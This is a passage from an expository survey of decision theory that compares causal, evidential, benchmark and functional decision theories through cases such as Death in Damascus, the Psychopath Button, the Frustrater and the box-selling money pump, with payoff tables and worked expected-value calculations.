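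Wedgwood foresaw the problem and suggested excluding some options before setting the benchmark, namely those you are virtually certain you will never choose and those that another option dominates, meaning that it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Podgorski finds this ad hoc, because an evidential decision theorist could use the same device to get two-boxing. As Briggs pointed out, it also lets a tiny change in an option's value change the verdict abruptly. Suppose that Babylon is worth −1 in every state, and that all three cities are worth −1 if Death expects you in Babylon. Babylon then matches its benchmark exactly while Aleppo and Damascus fall hundreds short of theirs, so only the exclusion stops Babylon from winning. If Babylon were slightly better in the state where Death expects you there, nothing would dominate it, so it would return to the calculation and win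 easily.

Podgorski also proves that a cleverer benchmark would not solve the problem. Suppose a theory gives each option an overall score, based on what the options are worth on the supposition that you choose each of them, and that a third option never changes how two others compare. Now let A and C be alike in what each is worth supposing you choose either, so that they tie. B must then compare with C exactly as it compares with A. But we can freely set the figures for how B fares against A, and against C, on the supposition that you choose something else, so those figures can't matter. Only what each option is worth supposing you choose it, which is its evidential value, can matter, and on that basis you would take one box.

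His own theory compares every pair of options, using Barnett's rule to decide whether one defeats the other, instead of giving each option an overall score. You may choose any option in the smallest set whose members defeat everything outside the set. Aleppo defeats both Damascus and Babylon, so you should go there whether or not Babylon is available. With the sample values for Gupta's case, cigars and cigarettes tie and both defeat abstaining, so you may smoke either. Adding an impermissible option never changes which of the other options are permissible.

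But matches can form a cycle. In a case from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, a perfect predictor has prepared three crates. If he predicted A, he put 1,000 in A, 1,001 in B and nothing in C. If he predicted B, he put 1 in C and nothing elsewhere, and if he predicted C, he left all the crates empty. B defeats A, C defeats B, and A defeats C. Podgorski's theory allows all three, so adding C makes it permissible to choose A, which B dominates. Podgorski accepts this as a puzzling case in which it is reasonable to allow any choice.

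### Ahmed's argument from transitivity

Ahmed denies that anyone can consistently hold both verdicts. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. *Push the Button* (2012) bases the point on transitivity, the principle that if you should prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you should prefer X to Z.

The argument uses the second, paid button from the previous section, which is no evidence of psychopathy. Let the fee be worth 1, and let Paul's credence that he is a psychopath be 0.01 unless he presses Egan's free button. Then:

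1. The free button is better than the paid one, because it saves the fee whether or not Paul is a psychopath. This is the reasoning that favours taking both boxes.
2. The paid button is better than refraining, because its expected value is 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 101 = 7.9.
3. Refraining is better than the free button. This is Egan's verdict.

These preferences form a circle. Ahmed thinks that is untenable, gives up the third, and concludes that causal decision theory stands.

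These preferences come from three separate choices, and Wedgwood rejects the demand that they form a single consistent ranking. He ranks options relative to those a person has, and nobody can face a choice between exactly two options and a choice among three at the same time. He constructs his own three-box example of cyclic preferences to show that his theory can't avoid them. Ahmed needs a principle that carries a ranking from one set of options to another, and Benchmark Theory gives a principled reason to deny it, since changing the options changes the comparisons.

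This reply does not settle what Paul should do when all three options are available. Wedgwood's exclusion rule removes the paid button because the free one dominates it. Paul should then refrain, although the paid button alone would have been a much better choice than refraining. On Podgorski's theory, each option defeats one of the others, so Paul may choose any of them. Adding the paid button thus makes it permissible for him to press the free one, which he expects would kill him. An evidential decision theorist would press the paid button.

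### Stability and the Sure Thing Principle

Benchmark Theory and Podgorski's theory are stable, meaning their advice doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to choose each option. Gallow illustrates the appeal of stability with an example in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*. Door P always hides $100, and choosing door X always costs you $100. A perfect predictor put $101 behind door Q if he expected you to choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you now think you will probably choose X, causal decision theory requires you to choose Q. But once you choose Q, you know there is nothing behind it.

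Gallow proves that no stable theory can satisfy his causal version of the Sure Thing Principle if it also meets two modest conditions. The principle concerns a fact that your choice can't affect. If two acts are equally rational supposing the fact doesn't hold, you can compare them just by supposing it does. The first condition is that the theory must rule out an option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every other option. The second is that, for someone neutral about risk, it must treat an expected $50 like a certain $50.

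The conflict appears in two games. In both, you may take box A or box B, and a perfect predictor normally puts $100 in the box he expects you not to take.

- In the first game there is a 20 per cent chance, whatever you choose, that he ignored his prediction and put the $100 in A. If he did, A is better. If he didn't, the boxes are symmetrical, so neither is better. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.
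- In the second game, taking A is evidence of a different exception. Supposing you take A, there is a 40 per cent chance that each box holds $50, and supposing you take B, there is no such chance. If each box holds $50, your choice makes no difference, and otherwise the boxes are again symmetrical. By the Sure Thing Principle, neither box is better overall.

But the expected values are the same in the two games. Supposing you take A, A is worth $20 and B $80. Supposing you take B, A is worth $100 and B nothing. A stable theory that meets Gallow's condition about risk must therefore treat the games alike, but the Sure Thing Principle requires it to treat them differently.

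Benchmark Theory and Barnett's rule favour A in both games, so they violate the principle in the second. Taking A in the second game is evidence that you are in a state where the options are equally good, which reduces the regret you should expect. Someone who thinks expected regret should guide choice can accept this, but a causal decision theorist will say that such a state gives no reason to choose either option. Standard causal decision theory satisfies the principle but is unstable. Gallow notes that Joyce's theory also violates the principle, although it isn't stable in his sense, because its advice can depend on where you start.

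### Drawing the opposite lesson

Noonan reverses Ahmed's argument in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*. He accepts that if taking both boxes is rational, then so is pressing Egan's button, but he is sure that pressing is irrational, so he concludes that you should take one box.

Noonan's main example is Egan's Newcomb's Firebomb. The opaque box certainly holds $1 million and a firebomb, and the transparent box holds $1,000. If the predictor expected you to take both, he fitted a trigger that burns the million when you open the transparent box. Noonan thinks taking both is plainly irrational. To link this case to Newcomb's problem, he adds an option that costs $100 more but is no evidence of a trigger, just as the paid button is no evidence of psychopathy. This option is clearly better than taking one box when those are the only two choices, and Noonan argues that it stays better when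 all three options are available. The reasoning behind two-boxing implies that taking the original two boxes is better than the added option, so taking them would be rational when all three are available and would stay rational if the added option were removed. Wedgwood would deny that a comparison between two options must still hold when there are three.

Noonan also has to explain why the usual case for two boxes fails. A two-boxer aims to get more than they would have got by taking one box. Noonan compares this to wanting to do better in a deal than your rival would have done in your place. If your rival would have made $1 million, that aim rules out settling for $900,000 but gives you no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million. Similarly, once you have decided on two boxes, you believe that one box would have brought you nothing. Your aim then amounts to getting more than nothing, and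 Noonan says you still can't deny that you could achieve this by taking one box. A two-boxer will answer that the aim was always to get the larger available sum. Noonan himself points out that in Newcomb's problem, unlike in the Firebomb, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did. Wedgwood's theory uses this difference to separate the cases.

Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, tries to keep both verdicts by revising evidential decision theory instead. His test uses a feature that matters to you and that your acts are evidence of but can't affect. You suppose first that the feature is present, then that it is absent, and check each time whether evidential reasoning would mislead you. His example, from Huw Price, has the structure of the Smoking Lesion. Coco loves chocolate, and a state that leads to migraine also makes people eat it. Coco should abstain according to evidential reasoning,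 but abstaining only deprives him of the pleasure, whether or not he is in that state.

Where the test shows that evidential reasoning misleads, Dohrn replaces your conditional credences with fictive ones that are equal for every act. Coco might use 0.3 for the state whether he eats or abstains, and eating then comes out better by the value of the pleasure. Paul can keep his real conditional credences, because evidential reasoning isn't bound to mislead him. If he is a psychopath, refraining saves his life. But Paul can't affect whether he is a psychopath either, and pressing is evidence that he is. The test therefore separates him from Coco only if it asks whether the evidential choice is worse whether or not the state holds. If being worse in one of those cases were enough, Paul would also have to use equal credences, and with a low enough credence that he is a psychopath, he would press.

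## Later cases in which causal decision theory turns down a safe option

Joyce's defence of causal decision theory depends on pressing the button and refraining being equally good once Paul has thought the matter through. Paul can then pick either, so the instability does him no harm. This defence is harder to make when he also has a third option that the instability does not affect. Since 2014 several philosophers have built cases of this kind, in which a predictor arranges things so that two of the options usually turn out badly for whoever takes them, while the third offers a modest but much better prospect.

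Suppose that the values of two options, A and B, add up to 100 whatever the predictor expected. Their causal expected utilities then also add up to 100, whatever your credences about the prediction, so at least one of them is 50 or more. If a third, safe option is worth 40, causal decision theory never recommends it. This remains true in deliberational equilibrium, where A and B tie at 50. Yet if the predictor is good, anyone who takes A or B should expect to get very little.

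### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's 2014 version adds to Death in Damascus a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin to decide which city you go to. Death can predict whether you will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee 1. Buying the toss gives you an even chance of survival, so it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, while going straight to either city means almost certain death. But your credences that Death is in Aleppo and that he is in Damascus add up to 1, so going straight to at least one of the cities has a causal expected utility of at least 5. Under causal decision theory, you should therefore refuse the toss, however small the fee.

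Joyce replies that someone who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city gives themselves a 50 per cent chance of surviving in Aleppo. The coin offers the same chance at a price, so they would be paying for something they think they already have. Joyce is right about their credences at that point, but they also believe that Death will almost certainly be in whichever city they choose without the coin. As in the Murder Lesion, the dispute is over which of these beliefs should guide the choice.

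Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, instead questions the story, arguing that Death's extraordinary foresight is hard to reconcile with a coin he can't foresee. Lu adds that once the story explains how Death makes his predictions, it is no longer clear that you should buy the toss. On this view, a causal decision theorist can perhaps accept the odd verdict. However, the case doesn't need an extraordinary predictor. With the values above, people who buy the toss do better on average whenever Death is right about more than 60 per cent of those who don't buy it. Someone could quite ordinarily guess a traveller's habits that well and still be unable to guess a coin toss.

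In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz considers what happens to people who reach the tie. Reasoning can't settle where they go, so something else must, such as a passing impulse. If Death can't foresee the impulse, they survive half the time without paying the fee, and so do better than an evidential decision theorist who paid for the coin toss. Ahmed's objection therefore works only if Death can foresee the impulse but not the toss.

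In that version indecision is unstable, as in Schwarz's other case, because it means certain death. A firm decision to buy the toss isn't stable either, because going straight to a city then looks just as safe and saves the fee. Schwarz suggests that causal decision theory may need a further rule for ranking states that are not equilibria. The best such state, by the measure he considers, is a decision to buy the toss. A causal decision theorist could therefore agree with Ahmed about the coin, but only by adding such a rule to the theory.

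### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells replace the coin with a sure gain. You may take one of two opaque boxes, A or B, or an envelope that holds $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put the whole $100 in B if he expected you to take A, the whole $100 in A if he expected you to take B, and $50 in each if he expected you to take the envelope.

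| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The two boxes add up to $100 in every column, so at least one of them always has a causal expected utility of $50 or more. But if the Frustrater is right nine times in ten and his errors are split evenly between the other two predictions, people who take a box get $7.50 on average, and most of them get nothing.

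Spencer and Wells think that you must take the envelope, and also that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although two-boxers also end up poorer than one-boxers. Two-boxers standardly explain that one-boxers usually choose in a room that contains over a million dollars, and two-boxers in a room that contains a thousand, so the difference in their winnings doesn't show who chose better. People who take a box from the Frustrater can't give this explanation, because everyone who meets him chooses in a room that contains $140.

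A variant brings the case into conflict with causal dominance, the principle that you should never take an option when another would do better no matter how things stand outside your control. You press a white or a black button and get the contents of the box of that colour. The predictor has put $100 in the box she expects you not to choose and nothing in the other. Pressing with your right hand earns you an extra $5, but she predicts right-handed presses with 90 per cent accuracy and left-handed ones with only 50 per cent. Whichever button you press, and wherever the money is, you would get $5 more by using your right hand. Yet people who press with their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50.

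Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand and that causal dominance is false. Rejecting causal dominance means giving up the usual argument for two-boxing, so they offer a narrower one. Their rule is that you must maximise causal expected utility when you can know which option does so and would still know it after choosing that option. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem meets this condition. No option meets it in the Frustrater, so the rule doesn't require you to take a box.

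They also suggest an everyday parallel, in which a commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take a ferry. She expects other commuters to think as she does, so whichever highway she chooses is likely to be jammed. In their version, the clear highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the jammed one is much slower. With those times, a commuter who thinks each highway equally likely to be jammed would take the ferry even under causal decision theory. The parallel works if the clear highway saves more time over the ferry than the jammed one loses. Suppose the ferry takes 60 minutes, the clear highway 30 and the jammed one 80. At even credences, each highway then has an expected time of 55 minutes, so causal decision theory tells her to drive, although she can expect to spend 80 minutes in traffic.

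### Risk and imprecise evidence

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that only a risk-neutral causal theory has to refuse the envelope. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a risk-averse person gives the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. In his example the weight is the probability squared. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25 per cent confident that it predicted each box. Box A then gives you a 75 per cent chance of at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of $50 more. Its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, so the envelope is better. If the Frustrater is right nine times in ten, deliberation ends in a three-way tie, with you about 85 per cent confident that you will take the envelope.

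On this view you may take the envelope, but you don't have to. If you are sure enough that the Frustrater expected you to take it, you should be almost certain that each box holds $50, and then even a very cautious person should prefer a box. Solomon thinks causal decision theorists should be content with this, because the only reason to always take the envelope is that people who take a box do badly on average, and causal decision theorists already reject that kind of reasoning. Those who consider risk aversion irrational can say that preferring the envelope is irrational too.

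The same approach helps less in other cases. Solomon accepts that it makes no difference in Dicing with Death, where every option carries the same risk of the same loss, but he argues that it helps with the Psychopath Button. In his figures, pressing is worth 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and Paul is 5 per cent confident that he is one even if he refrains. Pressing is then worth 45 to a risk-neutral Paul but −7.25 to a risk-averse one, so refraining becomes ratifiable. This result depends on the 5 per cent credence. With the figures used for Paul earlier (10, −100 and a credence of 0.01 if he refrains), pressing is still worth 7.8 to an equally risk-averse Paul, so refraining is still not ratifiable.

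Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, denies that the causal theory gives a recommendation in the Frustrater case. You know how likely each prediction is given your choice, but your evidence may not determine how likely each prediction is overall. In an example from Scott Sturgeon, a box contains an unknown number of coloured balls, of which exactly three are blue, and one of those three has a red spot. If you draw a blue ball, the probability that it has a spot is one third, but you have no basis for an exact probability of drawing a ball with a spot. The causal formula uses the overall probability of each prediction, so if your evidence doesn't support one, you can't calculate the causal expected utility of either of the Frustrater's boxes.

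Borchert shows that the envelope isn't necessarily the wrong choice just because some box beats it whatever credences you have. Suppose that one option pays $10 for certain, a second pays $11 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and a third pays $11 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise. One of the other two beats the first option however the coin lands, but the first is still the sensible choice. A causal decision theorist could therefore add a rule for imprecise credences, such as choosing the option whose lowest expected value, across all the credences your evidence allows, is highest. That value is $40 for the envelope and may be close to zero for each box. However, the rule can lead people to refuse free information.

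The main objection is that you can work out how likely each prediction is from how likely you are to make each choice. Borchert thinks it is a fallacy to treat your confidence that you will take one box as a reason to take the other. Joyce would say that the reason is where the money probably is, and your inclinations are just evidence about that. Joyce's account of Egan's cases depends on such evidence, so a causal decision theorist who accepts Borchert's reply can't easily keep Joyce's too.

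### An offer that loses money

In the Frustrater, a causal decision theorist only misses a gain. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a case in which one loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

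A purchased box contains the $3 only if the seller was wrong, so the buyer loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Refusing costs nothing. But at most one box is empty, so the buyer's credences that each is full add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so causal decision theory recommends buying. Once the buyer has paid, they agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

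The seller's predictions don't need to be especially accurate. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The better box then looks worth at least five cents more than its price, while buyers lose five and a half cents on average. A buyer could avoid this by tossing a coin that she can't predict. But if she can tell when someone is choosing at random, she can empty both boxes in those cases, which makes tossing the coin look worse than not buying.

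Risk aversion does not always protect the buyer. With Solomon's squared weights, a box you think is equally likely to be full or empty is worth −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, so you would decline. If the seller is right 90 per cent of the time and puts $6 in the boxes, the same calculation gives +$0.50, so you would buy, and buyers lose 40 cents on average. The rule for imprecise credences does better, and Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves count it among the promising repairs. Someone who follows it can decline the offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

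Adding an earlier choice turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing on Tuesday, and knows they will follow causal decision theory and buy a box. A causal decision theorist treats their own future choices like any other future event, so on Monday the buyer expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday and pays $0.20 to avoid it. The buyer loses $0.20 for certain, although they could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

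Causal decision theorists already accept that their preferences can change over time. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined them, they would pay to bind themselves to taking one box, and afterwards they take two, because binding themselves no longer affects what is in the box. Between Monday and Tuesday, however, they lose no such influence over the boxes. The theory evaluates Tuesday's choice differently only because it is now in the present instead of the future. They could avoid the certain loss by following on Tuesday the plan they would have chosen on Monday, but this doesn't help someone who faces only Tuesday's offer.

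Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* uses the same difference between present and future choices to construct a case in which a causal decision theorist turns down a free $1,000, because accepting it means choosing between two such boxes in five minutes instead of now. In another case, from Spencer, you can either take $35 or enter a room and face the Frustrater. A causal decision theorist takes the $35 because they expect that in the room they would choose a box and find little in it, even though the envelope there holds $40. Solomon replies that a risk-averse causal decision theorist who expects to take the envelope would go in, but anyone who dismisses the preference for the envelope as irrational needs a different reply.

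### Combining the envelope with two-boxing

Many people who want to take the envelope also want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to do both. There are again two boxes and an envelope containing $40, but you can take the envelope for free or pay $20 for it. One predictor distributes $200 between the boxes as the Frustrater does. A second adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expected you to pay.

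| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Take box B | 200 | 0 | 100 | 140 |
| Take the envelope free | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Paying is like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because it is always $20 worse than taking the envelope free, but people who pay end up richer. Someone who takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore refuse to pay, and someone who takes the envelope in the Frustrater's original case should still avoid the boxes, so a person who does both should take the free envelope. If the predictors are perfect, evidential decision theory recommends paying, which is worth 60 on its formula, against 40 for the free envelope and 0 for a box. Causal decision theory recommends a box, since one of them is always worth at least 60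 more than the free envelope.

Compromises between the two formulas also fail. If you give the evidential value more than half the weight, paying beats the free envelope, and otherwise one of the boxes does. Gallow's own theory, which compares options in pairs much as Barnett's does, recommends the envelope in the original Frustrater but the boxes when they hold $200. Spencer's theory uses the most detailed facts about the past that still leave some option best after you have chosen it. In the combined problem, those facts can't include the contents of the envelope or the boxes, and the theory recommends paying.

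Wedgwood's Benchmark Theory chooses the free envelope. When the benchmark is the average of all four options, the free envelope scores −25, paying scores −45 and each box scores −65. So the two verdicts can be combined, but only in a theory open to Podgorski's objection that adding a poor option can reverse the ranking of the others.

### Functional decision theory

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use these cases to argue for giving up two-boxing. They think causal decision theory overlooks a way the world depends on your choice. To predict you well, Death must work through something close to your own decision procedure, so if that procedure had produced a different answer, he would have predicted differently. Their alternative is functional decision theory, which comes from AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It tells you to choose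 the output of your procedure that would have the best results, including its results wherever anyone else runs or models the same procedure.

In Dicing with Death, a functional decision theorist reasons that if their procedure produced "Aleppo", Death would be in Aleppo, so they buy the coin. In Newcomb's problem they take one box, as an evidential decision theorist does, but the two disagree in a case about termites. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter only if either your house has no termites and you will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or it has termites and you won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. A functional decision theorist refuses, because no output of their procedure affects whether there are termites.

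The theory's verdicts on Egan's two cases differ. Soares and Levinstein treat being a psychopath as a matter of how you would act in various circumstances, which your decision procedure determines. If you pressed the button you would be a psychopath, so you should refrain. No lesion can change what a mathematical function outputs, so in their version of the Murder Lesion, the lesion changes how likely people are to shoot or abstain automatically, without following the function. When Mary does follow it, her choice is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, so her chance of having it is the population rate of 20 per cent. On Joyce's payoffs, shooting then keeps its initial score of 2, and she should shoot.

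Mary should therefore do what most people think is irrational. Soares and Levinstein consider this correct for their version of the story, but allow that other versions could have other answers. They also say that Paul's case could be modelled the same way. If psychopathy is a condition that influences his choices but doesn't consist in them, and he starts out 5 per cent confident that he has it, he should press, according to the theory. Egan's description leaves open whether psychopathy is that kind of condition.

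The theory is also incomplete. To apply it, you have to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has a full account of such suppositions. But Schwarz's main objection, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is to the theory's advice. Suppose that a blackmailer who is very good but not perfect at predicting people threatens to ruin you unless you pay him $1, and that you will never be in this position again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

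He concedes that he can't prove this from premises both sides accept, and that selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following the functional theory. But he doesn't think that makes it rational to accept ruin to save a dollar. The objection is weaker against the theory's advice to buy the coin, because a traveller who buys it isn't giving up anything they know they could have.
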